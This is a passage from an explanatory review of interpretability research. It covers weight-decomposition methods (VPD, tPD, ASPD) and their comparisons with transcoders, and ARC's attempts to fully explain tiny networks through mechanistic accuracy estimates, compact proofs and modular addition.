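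The same rule should let researchers combine explanations. If one set of parts explains the model's output on one prompt and a second set explains its output on another, a network with both sets should still handle both prompts. Researchers could then build an explanation of the whole model from explanations of single prompts.

The network that predicts importance is an eight-layer transformer. Its listed dimensions imply roughly 540 million parameters, about eight times as many as the model it helps to explain.

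### How much of the model the parts reproduce

About 10,000 of the 38,912 available subcomponents ended up in use, and an average token needs 205 of them. The table gives the loss on new text when the subcomponents run without the leftover difference. The last column shows what share of its total training computation the original model had used when it had the same loss.

| Which subcomponents run | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
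|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Important ones, with the rest at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Language models make most of their progress early in training, so the small rise from 2.71 to 2.94 still means that the subcomponents VPD marks as important reproduce a noticeably weaker model than the original.

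The adversary can do far more damage than random strengths. Bushnaq and colleagues let it search for longer and longer, and measured the divergence between the altered and original output probabilities, which is zero when they are identical:

| Steps of the adversary's search | Divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A divergence of 25 means the altered model gives almost no probability to the tokens the original expects. Some combinations of supposedly unneeded parts therefore strongly affect the output, even though the adversary had to use the same strengths for every text in the batch.

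It is hard to say how damaging this is, because complete robustness would be the wrong target. In a network with superposition, idle circuits add a little noise to every output, and a strong enough adversary could keep only the noise that pushes in one direction. Bushnaq and colleagues do not know how much robustness is enough. They suggest asking whether a decomposition survives the removals that researchers are likely to make, and they expect that better training could make it much more robust. Until this question is settled, researchers can only hope that explanations of single prompts will combine into an explanation of the model.

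### A fairer comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with transcoders, the wider networks that replace MLP layers. They used per-layer transcoders, which each replace one layer, and cross-layer transcoders, whose features can also write to later layers. When they replaced all four MLP layers at once, VPD raised the loss less than either kind of transcoder at the same sparsity. This held for three measures of sparsity.

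That comparison favoured VPD, which learns from the model's final output, whereas transcoders normally learn to copy each layer's output. The researchers therefore trained new transcoders on the final output too. Some always received the original model's activations as input during training. Others received activations that already contained the errors of earlier transcoders. The table shows the rise in loss for per-layer transcoders and for VPD when each kind of input was used in testing:

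| Method | Tested on original inputs | Tested on inputs with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original inputs | 0.18 at best | about 2.9–3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on inputs with errors | about 1.6–2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| VPD | about 0.32–0.42 | about 0.32–0.42 |

VPD no longer leads when the transcoders are tested under the conditions they were trained for. A transcoder that had learned only what its MLP layer does should handle either kind of input, so the large losses when training and test conditions differ suggest that the transcoders learned partly to compensate for one another's errors. VPD has less room to do this because its parts stay within the original architecture. Its stability across conditions is better evidence for the method than the first comparison.

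The researchers used an intruder test to measure how easy the parts were to interpret. In this test, a language model sees several passages on which a part is active and one on which it isn't, and has to find the odd one out. VPD's parts scored about as well as the features of ordinary transcoders once the researchers ignored importances below 0.1.

VPD also seems to avoid feature splitting, in which a method given more features divides broad ones into ever narrower ones. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the original, VPD always used between 6,500 and 7,000. (This count is stricter than the one that gave 10,000.) Transcoders, by contrast, used nearly all the features they were given.

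In a second test, 57.0% of the features of a small per-layer transcoder had more than one close match in a larger one, compared with 2.7% of subcomponents between the smallest and largest VPD runs. This result is less convincing because VPD's subcomponents often lack even one close match in another run. When the researchers repeated VPD with different random seeds, the average similarity between a subcomponent and its best match was only 0.28, on a scale where identical subcomponents score 1 and untrained ones score 0.01. The reading and writing directions, compared separately, scored 0.52 and 0.48, while the directions of standard per-layer transcoders scored 0.81.

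Some of this variation is harmless, because a computation that needs several rank-one parts can be split among them in many ways. Bushnaq and colleagues also doubt that a network has only one correct decomposition. Still, anyone who names a single subcomponent should check whether it reappears in a second run.

### Attention spread over several heads

Researchers usually study attention one head at a time, but VPD's subcomponents can span all six heads in a layer. A query subcomponent reads one direction from the residual stream and writes a separate piece for each head, and a key subcomponent does the same. The score in head h for attending from one token to an earlier one is then a sum over pairs:

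```
score in head h = Σ over pairs (q, k) of
                  (amount q reads at the current token)
                  × (match between q and k in head h)
                  × (amount k reads at the earlier token)
```

The match also depends on the distance between the two tokens, because this model encodes position by rotating queries and keys. Bushnaq and colleagues concentrated on the second attention layer, where 15 query and 48 key subcomponents are in use, and described three behaviours:

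| Query subcomponent matters on | Key subcomponent matters on | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly every token | Nearly every token | Attention to the last few tokens |
| Nearly every token (the same subcomponent) | Punctuation, brackets, line breaks and some common words | Attention to earlier boundaries in the text |
| Verbs such as "is" and "seems" | "It", or "there" and "here" | Attention from the verb to the start of phrases such as "it is" |

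The best evidence is for attention to recent tokens. The head that does this most strongly puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, and a conventional analysis would probably have identified only that head. But switching off a single query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that showed this behaviour, while switching off any other had no visible effect. The heads seem to read largely different directions from those tokens. Spreading the behaviour across heads may therefore let the layer carry more information than one head could, although the measurements behind this idea are weak.

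The verb example shows that a subcomponent's name can depend on whether researchers measure its activity or its effect on the output. The query subcomponent is strongly active on most linking verbs, including the one in "she is". But it usually affects the output only when "it", "there" or a similar word came earlier, because otherwise no key matches it. Even the name "detector of phrases like 'it is'" overstates how selective the query-key pair is, since the pair also links verbs to an unrelated "it" in a previous sentence.

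The subcomponents that matter on nearly every token also point to a limit of VPD, which separates computations by the tokens on which they matter. If a layer performed two computations on every token, the losses would do little to separate them.

### "The princess lost her crown"

To see how subcomponents work together, Bushnaq and colleagues gave the model the prompt "The princess lost", after which it assigns "her" a probability of 0.586. They kept the subcomponents fixed and trained new importances for this prediction alone, once with the adversary and once without. They then drew the remaining subcomponents as an attribution graph. Each link shows a gradient-based estimate of how strongly one subcomponent directly affects another on this prompt.

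The table gives the probability of "her" in each graph. The third column shows the probability with every mask at its lowest allowed value, and the last column shows it after the adversary has searched for four steps.

| Pruning | Subcomponents | Masks at minimum | Random masks | Adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the adversary | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| Without it | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |

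The small graph is easy to read. Four of its subcomponents form a path that starts at "princess" in the first MLP layer, picks up that the word is female, and carries this information to "lost" through the last attention layer. The other two are in the third MLP layer, where they respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely. These paths also have the strongest effects in the large graph, so the pruning did not create them. Removing the last subcomponent of the first path from the intact model changes its top prediction to "his".

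The small graph leaves out everything that suppresses other continuations. It gives "her" a probability of 0.895, which is higher than the intact model's. This is a warning sign, because an accurate account should also reproduce the model's uncertainty. When the adversary can restore some of the missing subcomponents without the ones that normally balance them, the probability of "her" falls almost to zero. Training with random masks instead of the adversary gave 14 subcomponents and failed in the same way. This supports the concern about masks that Drori's replication raised, and Bushnaq and colleagues expect the same problem to affect much of the earlier work on circuits.

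The graph with 150 subcomponents is more trustworthy but much less useful to a reader. The researchers traced its strongest paths and did not try to understand the rest. It isn't complete either, since only four steps of the adversary's search lowered the probability to 0.443.

"The prince lost" gave a similar pair of graphs, with 160 and six subcomponents. The larger graph shares 95 of these with the graph for the princess. In the smaller graph, the path that carries gender is less specific than its female counterpart and responds in both male and female contexts. When the researchers ran the princess prompt on the prince's six subcomponents, the model output "his". The model may therefore default to "his" unless something signals a woman.

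In a second example, a test that used only minimum masks would wrongly suggest that a whole layer is irrelevant. After "< u , v", the model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. Removing the second attention layer's output subcomponents at "v" from the intact model lowers this to 0.015, so the layer matters. When the same subcomponents are removed from the large graph, the probability stays close to 1 with the masks at their minimum but falls to 0.021 with adversarial masks.

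Bushnaq and colleagues say that none of these graphs is an algorithm. Nobody could compute the model's output from a graph alone, because each link reduces a non-linear interaction to one number that holds for one prompt. Gradients can also understate an effect, for instance when an attention head already gives nearly all its attention to one token. A full explanation would have to describe how each subcomponent affects the next for any input, and the researchers have only begun to study this.

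### Rewriting how the model ends an emoticon

If a subcomponent has a clear function, we should be able to change that function by editing the weights. Bushnaq and colleagues found six subcomponents in the third MLP layer that respond to the first character of emoticons such as ":)" and hardly at all to the same characters elsewhere. In one of them, they kept the reading direction and replaced the writing direction with one that raises the score of the letter "o". The edited model then tended to turn emoticons into surprised faces, ":o".

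For comparison, they used LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method, to train small adjustments to the same matrix. Each training example was an emoticon with 20 tokens on either side. The training objective was to predict "o" while changing the model's predictions for the other tokens as little as possible.

| Method | Side effects near emoticons | Side effects in other text |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA with 10 examples | Smaller than the manual edit's | Larger than the manual edit's |
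| LoRA with 947 examples | Smaller | Smaller |

Ordinary fine-tuning therefore works better when it has enough examples. The researchers also say they chose emoticons because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents that served only that task. But the comparison favoured LoRA in one respect, because its training examples were passages where the chosen subcomponent mattered, and these were found using the decomposition. Editing by hand may be more useful where labelled examples are scarce, or where someone needs to know exactly what an edit changed.

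### Splitting only the weights that a task uses

Decomposing a whole model takes a lot of compute, and many questions concern only a small part of its behaviour. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) therefore proposes targeted parameter decomposition (tPD), a method for finding only the subcomponents that process a chosen set of inputs.

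Running an ordinary decomposition on those inputs alone does not work well. A few prompts produce activations in only a few directions, and the subcomponents can do anything at all in the others. The earlier decomposition of GPT-2 on two sentences about athletes was open to this problem. tPD adds a second stream of general text and gives each matrix a catch-all part, equal to whatever the subcomponents leave over:

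- On the chosen inputs, the adversary may weaken or remove the catch-all part, so the subcomponents have to produce the output by themselves.
- On general text, the catch-all part stays fully on and can do most of the work.

The penalty on importance applies to both streams. Anything needed only for general text ends up in the catch-all part, and the remaining subcomponents learn to interfere with general text as little as possible.

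After some smaller checks, Vigouroux and Sharkey used tPD to find every subcomponent that the four-layer model uses to process CSS, the language that styles web pages. This took about 7% of the computation of the full VPD run and found 1,638 subcomponents. A model made of only these stayed fairly close to the original on CSS, with a divergence of about 0.6, but broke down on every other language they tried. In English it mostly repeated "the". Some subcomponents were surprisingly specific, such as one that responds to indentation in CSS but not in Python.

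They then applied tPD to a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters outside its embeddings, and studied two lines that are very common in Python code. After "import numpy as" the model predicts "np", and after "import pandas as" it predicts "pd". tPD found 248 subcomponents, some specific to one line and some shared. Removing those specific to one line erased that line's completion and left the model almost unchanged on other text. Subcomponents from a decomposition without the second stream also reproduced the two completions, but removing them badly damaged the model's performance on other text.

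In a stricter test, Vigouroux and Sharkey swapped the writing directions of two pairs of subcomponents, one pair in an attention layer and the other in an MLP layer. The edited model completed "numpy" with "pd" and "pandas" with "np", even in the middle of real code, and most other predictions hardly changed. They tried only these two pairs. tPD's training doesn't reward subcomponents for being rewirable, so this result is stronger evidence that they correspond to something in the model than erasing them is. But the test was an easy case, because each completion is a short memorised sequence. Facts that the model can express in many ways would be harder to isolate.

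The parts tPD finds depend on the inputs it is given. In the four-layer model, it used 77 subcomponents for the numpy and pandas lines, whereas the full VPD decomposition uses 1,708 on the same lines. When two subcomponents always act together on the chosen inputs, tPD can merge them, so its parts may be coarser than those a full decomposition would find.

Duplicate mechanisms are a more serious problem. If a model computes the same thing twice and either copy is enough, the penalty on importance favours leaving one out. Vigouroux and Sharkey built a small transformer that learned to copy a number in two separate layers, and tPD missed many of the duplicated parts. They found preliminary signs that the CSS decomposition had missed some too. If someone tried to erase dangerous knowledge from a model, a missed copy could restore it. The problem is also unsolved for full decompositions, which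 use the same penalty.

### Larger models and a challenge to VPD

The main outside criticism of VPD comes from Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026). In *Weights Read and Write Features*, they argue that VPD works poorly in larger models because it learns mostly from the final output, which may be many layers away from the matrix being split. Their rival method, Activation-Supported Parameter Decomposition (ASPD), trains each matrix's parts to reproduce that matrix's own output.

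ASPD also ties each part of the weights to a feature of the activations. An encoder like a sparse autoencoder's describes the residual stream with a few active features, and each one switches on one rank-one part of the matrix. The features have to reproduce the residual stream, and the active parts have to reproduce the matrix's output. A researcher can then describe a part by the feature it reads or writes.

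Cao and colleagues tested one matrix in each of three models with up to 8 billion parameters. They used an intruder test, in which guessing scores 0.2, and an editing test. For the editing test, they removed the parts with the strongest estimated effect on a chosen feature and measured how well the change stayed confined to that feature. A score of 1 means the result was no better than removing random parts.

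| Method | Intruder test: GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B | Editing test: GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

On the two larger models, VPD's parts could be recognised no better than by chance, and adding ASPD's local training signal helped only a little. These are poor results for a method whose developers hope to apply it to much larger models, but the test may have put VPD at a disadvantage. Cao and colleagues trained it on 2 billion tokens, whereas the settings Bushnaq and colleagues list for their own run come to about 13 billion. Cao and colleagues also gave the penalty on importance the same weight in all three models, although Bushnaq and colleagues describe it as one of the settings that most needs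 tuning. Cao and colleagues tried one version that adjusts the penalty automatically and another that ignores low importances, and report that neither changed their conclusions. The editing test may also favour ASPD because it measures success by the features of a sparse autoencoder. That autoencoder was trained separately, but ASPD's parts are built around features of the same kind.

Unlike VPD, ASPD also does not require its parts to add up to the original weights, or unneeded parts to be removable in any combination. When Cao and colleagues added these requirements to a transcoder, which they treat as a special case of their method, the results generally got worse. ASPD's parts are therefore easier to read and edit in these tests, but its training does less to ensure that they follow the steps of the original matrix.

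Removing parts from the real weights offers a partial check. Cao and colleagues applied ASPD to all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small, with 442,368 parts in total, and looked for the known circuit for indirect object identification. In one of its induction heads, they found a query part active on names and a key part active on tokens that follow names. Subtracting this pair from the head's weights suppressed its induction pattern. Subtracting a pair from a later head, which helps the model avoid repeating a name, removed most of that head's attention to the repeated name.

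These edits show that the pairs matter to those heads in the actual model. However, earlier work had made the search easier by establishing which heads to examine and what each one did. The parts were also coarser than the circuit requires. To continue a pattern involving "John", the induction head must find what came after "John", but the part Cao and colleagues found there responds to tokens that follow any name.

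## Networks of a few hundred parameters that are still not explained

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to check AI systems from their internals, has worked on networks about 150,000 times smaller than the one Bushnaq and colleagues split into parts. ARC's *AlgZoo* (January 2026) is a collection of recurrent networks and transformers with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The largest one ARC believes it "more-or-less" fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC says it has failed to fully understand the next one it studied closely, which has 432.

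### Finding the second-largest number

ARC has spent most of its time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. For the list 2, 5, 3, 4, the answer is the last position. The inputs are real numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution, so the hidden state varies continuously, unlike the discrete states that MIPS turns into code. The network reads one number x at a time:

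```
h ← ReLU(W·h + v·x)     for each number, starting from h = 0
scores = U·h            after the last number
```

The highest score marks the network's answer. With d hidden units and n numbers, W has d² weights, v has d and U has n·d. A network with two units has 10 weights in total for two numbers, one with four units has 32 for three numbers, and one with 16 units has 432 for ten numbers.

In a list of two, the second-largest number is simply the smaller one. ARC wrote down weights that always find it:

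```
v = [ 1]     W = [−1   1]     U = [ 1  −1]
    [−1]         [ 1  −1]         [−1   1]
```

For the list 3, 5, the hidden state is (3, 0) after the first number and (2, 0) after the second. The scores are 2 and −2, so the network correctly picks the first position.

The trained 10-parameter network has less tidy weights and gets about 1 list in 13,000 wrong. To explain that figure, ARC first rescaled the hidden units, which leaves the function unchanged, so that both weights in v became 1 or −1. It then looked at the difference between the two scores, D, which is negative when the network picks the first position. D is linear within each of six wedges of the plane of possible inputs:

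```
D = a·x₀ − b·x₁      with a and b positive, and different in each wedge
```

In four of the wedges, knowing which of a and b is larger is enough to prove that the network is always right. For example, if both numbers are positive and the second is larger, D must be negative whenever b exceeds a. The other two wedges contain the line where the two numbers are equal, so the network is reliable there only if a and b are almost the same, and they agree to about one part in 2,048. The mismatch tilts the boundary between the network's two answers slightly away from the line. The inputs between the boundary and the line make up a fraction 1/(2π × 2,048) of all inputs, or about 1 in 13,000.

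### Estimating accuracy without running the network

ARC treats this calculation as the standard for a good explanation. It wants an explanation that lets someone deduce the network's accuracy from its weights, and it calls the deduced figure a mechanistic estimate. Ablations and interchange interventions instead test an explanation by running the network on sample inputs.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example of the difference. Suppose we expect a network's average output to be 0 from what we know of its structure, but the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs we try. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimate would count those 100 inputs as 1 and leave all the others at 0, because nothing we know about the structure links them to the inputs we tried. A better mechanistic estimate would need a reason why the network outputs 1.

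For practical purposes, ARC judges an estimate by its error for a given amount of computation, and the estimate should do at least as well as sampling. The calculation for the 10-parameter network meets this standard, since a handful of operations gave an error rate that would take tens of thousands of samples to measure. ARC conjectures that an estimate that meets this standard exists for any network, given suitable information about its structure. Because that information could include the answer itself, ARC requires the same explanation to answer many randomly chosen questions about the network. For AlgZoo, ARC suggests adding noise to the weights and averaging the error over many altered networks.

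ARC's definition of full understanding is stricter and counts surprise in bits. Checking a sign that could have gone either way costs one bit, and finding that two numbers agree to one part in 2,048 costs 11. The explanation above adds up as follows:

| Check | Bits |
|---|---|
| Signs of the 10 weights, and whether each entry of W is larger than 1 in size | 14 |
| Which of a and b is larger in four wedges | 4 |
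| Near-equality of a and b in two wedges | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

A network is fully understood if the total, in bits, is no greater than the bits of selection that training applied to its weights. ARC considers 40 bits of selection plausible for this network but did not measure it directly.

Neither standard requires an explanation that people can read. ARC expects that explanations of real networks may be as large and incomprehensible as the networks themselves, and that an algorithm would use them to produce the estimate. It describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not as "interpretability". An explanation could therefore meet ARC's standard without identifying any module that people can name.

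### Five named units out of sixteen

Checking every linear piece soon becomes impractical because the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of steps. For the 32-parameter network, which is right 98.5% of the time, ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to reduce the number of checks. The estimate roughly matches the one from sampling, though ARC is less sure that it amounts to full understanding. The analysis also helped ARC hand-build a network that is 99.99% accurate.

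The 432-parameter network is right 95.3% of the time, and here ARC turned to naming units. After rescaling, five of the 16 hidden units have weights close to 1, −1 or 0 and depend almost entirely on one another. With the weights rounded, their updates are:

```
u2 ← ReLU(u2 + u4)
u4 ← ReLU(x − u2 − u4)
u7 ← ReLU(u2 + u4 − x)
u6 ← ReLU(u2 − x)
u1 ← ReLU(u2 + u4 + u6 − u7 − x)
```

All the values on the right come from the previous step. Unit 2 holds the largest number before the newest one (or zero, if they were all negative), and unit 4 holds the amount by which the newest number exceeds it. Unit 7 holds the amount by which the newest number falls short of it. Units 6 and 1 do the same as unit 7, except that unit 6 ignores the number just before the newest, and unit 1 ignores the one before that. On the list 2, 5, 3, 4, the rounded units take these values:

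| Number read | Unit 2 | Unit 4 | Unit 7 | Unit 6 | Unit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, unit 7 is above zero, so 4 is not the largest number so far. Unit 1 is zero, so 4 would be the largest if the 5 were left out. Together, these two values show that 4 is the second-largest. ARC extended this idea into a hand-built network with 22 hidden units. The network compares the maxima left after dropping each of the ten numbers in turn, and is 99% accurate.

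The explanation of the trained network ends there. Most of the other 11 units have many strong connections, and ARC could not match most of the trained units to units in the hand-built network. It also did not work out how much error the rounding introduces, though this error grows as the units become more complicated.

These names are derived from the weights, so they are better supported than most of the unit names in earlier sections, but they can't be used to estimate accuracy. Someone who assumed that the trained network carried out the same plan as the hand-built one would expect about 99%, but the actual figure is 95.3%. The difference must come from the rounding errors and the unnamed units, which the account omits.

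Sampling is also hard to beat on such a small network. Running the network on 10,000 random lists takes about 29 million multiplications and typically estimates its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. ARC has challenged other researchers to match sampling on this network and says it would consider success a major breakthrough.

### Two readers try the larger network

Two readers tried to meet ARC's challenge in the comments on its post. The first studied units 1, 6, 7 and 8 and found that, before the newest number enters, their values closely follow a weighted sum of the largest and second-largest numbers so far (R² = 0.992, where 1 is a perfect fit). The weights depend on how long ago the largest number appeared. This fits ARC's account of units 1, 6 and 7, because the maximum after ignoring one number is the largest number, or the second-largest if the largest was ignored. The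 reader acknowledged that the explanation was far from complete by ARC's standards. It left out most of the units and did not explain how the network tracks the second-largest number's position.

Martin Keane found that ablating almost any unit badly damaged the network's accuracy, so the five named units cannot be solving the task alone. He also found that the hidden state moves along a spiral as the network reads the list, and that the final weights convert the angle on this spiral into a position. A smaller correction separates lists in which the largest number comes first from those in which the second-largest does.

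Another participant asked Keane to turn this into an estimate of the network's accuracy, which would mean deducing the patterns from the weights instead of observing them. Keane then worked out which ReLUs are active at each step. Once those are known, the remaining steps are linear and can be combined into one matrix. However, Keane did not produce an accuracy figure in the thread, so the account does not meet ARC's standard.

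One of Keane's experiments suggests that Keane's formula for the network's final state leaves out numbers that affect accuracy. When Keane set every number except the two largest to zero, the network was right 100% of the time, so its mistakes on ordinary lists must depend on the other eight numbers. The formula includes only the largest two, so it can't be used alone to estimate how often the network makes mistakes.

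### Shorter proofs from better explanations

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), which ARC funded, sets a related standard. It uses an explanation of a network to prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy. A good explanation should make the proof short and the bound close to the true accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends this method because the method assesses an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together.

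Their networks find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each is a transformer with one attention head and no MLP. The researchers trained 151 of them from different random seeds. The head attends about 3.4 times as much to a number as to the number one below it, regardless of order, and copies what it attends to. The largest number therefore usually dominates the output.

The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies, which rely on this explanation to different degrees. The table gives averages for three of them, with the number of arithmetic operations as the measure of a proof's length:

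| Proof | How it works | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Runs all 16.8 million possible lists | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | Checks only lists with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | Also groups small numbers together and assumes the worst about each group | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The cubic proof can skip most lists because attention produces a weighted average. If the network is right on the simpler lists made from a list's own numbers, it must also be right on the full list. The sub-cubic proof relies on attention depending almost entirely on a number's size. It also exploits the fact that certain quantities barely vary, without which its guarantee would fall from 70.2% to 34.9%.

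Some of the short proofs replace the table of attention scores with a rank-one matrix that records only size. The closer a network's real table was to rank one, the higher the guarantee tended to be, even among proofs of the same length. The correlation was moderate (R² = 0.41 for the strategy with the clearest trend), but it supports the idea that proofs can be used to measure how faithful an explanation is.

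The main obstacle was noise in the weights. The table of attention scores is a product of several weight matrices, each of which is a simple matrix plus a small remainder with no visible structure. These remainders hardly matter in the real network, but a proof that simplifies each matrix separately has to allow for the worst way they could combine. This made the possible error orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the guarantee was useless. Multiplying the matrices out avoids the problem but lengthens the proof.

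Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors fail to build up. They suggest settling for estimates of what typically happens, as ARC does. A mechanistic estimate can assume that unexplained remainders mostly cancel, but it will be wrong when they don't.

### In what sense modular addition is understood

The network most often described as fully understood adds two numbers modulo a fixed number p, as on a clock face with p hours. Nanda, Chan and colleagues reported in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) that they had fully reverse engineered it. They found that the network represents each number as an angle and uses trigonometric identities to add the angles, and they confirmed this by examining its weights and activations and by ablating particular frequencies.

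Their account described what enters and leaves the MLP layer, but not how the layer gets from one to the other. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, filled this gap for a closely related transformer with p = 59, whose attention is fixed. Earlier researchers had checked what its MLP computes by running every possible input. Yip and colleagues found that the layer approximates an integral:

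```
∫ ReLU[cos(k(a+b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ  =  ⅔ · cos(k(a+b−c))
```

The integral runs over a full circle of angles φ, and k is one of a few frequencies the network uses. The right-hand side is the score for the answer c and is highest when c equals a + b. Each neuron contributes one thin rectangle to the area under the curve. Its input weights set the angle φ, and its output weights use almost exactly twice that angle, as the formula requires.

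The neurons also have weaker secondary frequencies, usually double the main one. These compensate when the main calculation's scores nearly vanish, as they do for some pairs of inputs. Before Yip and colleagues explained the secondary frequencies, the accepted formula for this kind of network fitted its scores with an R² of 0.86, compared with 0.98 for the formula for Nanda and colleagues' original network.

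Yip and colleagues then used the integral to bound the MLP's error without running every input. A bound of 1 would be useless. Theirs was between 0.48 and 0.70, depending on the frequency, while the actual error was only 0.03 to 0.05. They attribute the gap to not fully understanding how the rectangles' errors cancel. The explanation also does not fit every network trained in this way. Only 100 of 151 training runs produced a network in which every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output weights.

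Researchers therefore know the algorithm for modular addition and what nearly every part of the network contributes to it, but they cannot yet derive the network's small error from that knowledge alone. Size is also a poor guide to how hard a network is to explain. This transformer has roughly 200,000 parameters, hundreds of times as many as the AlgZoo network that ARC could not explain, but its neurons all follow one formula.

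### Later results on random networks

ARC has since made progress on networks with random weights. Its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (May 2026) describes a method that estimates a network's average output without running the network. It calculates the mean, variance and some higher-order statistics of each layer's activations from the same statistics for the previous layer. On MLPs with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation.

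The method assumes that activations are close to normally distributed and tracks only the simplest deviations, but training can make more complicated ones important. The accompanying paper, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), suggests that an estimator for trained networks would probably need information about how training went.

Depth is a problem even in networks with random weights. In June 2026, ARC announced a public contest to improve its methods. The first scored phase used random networks with 32 layers. An entrant, jamesrahenry, reported in August that estimates from carefully chosen samples had beaten purely analytic ones in that phase.

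None of these results covers the AlgZoo networks, and no published method appears to have met the challenge for the 432-parameter one. ARC still described such estimates for trained networks as challenging "even for tiny models" when it announced the contest. It also expects recurrent networks to be much harder than MLPs even when their weights are random, because reusing the same weights at every step makes complicated structure more likely to arise by chance.
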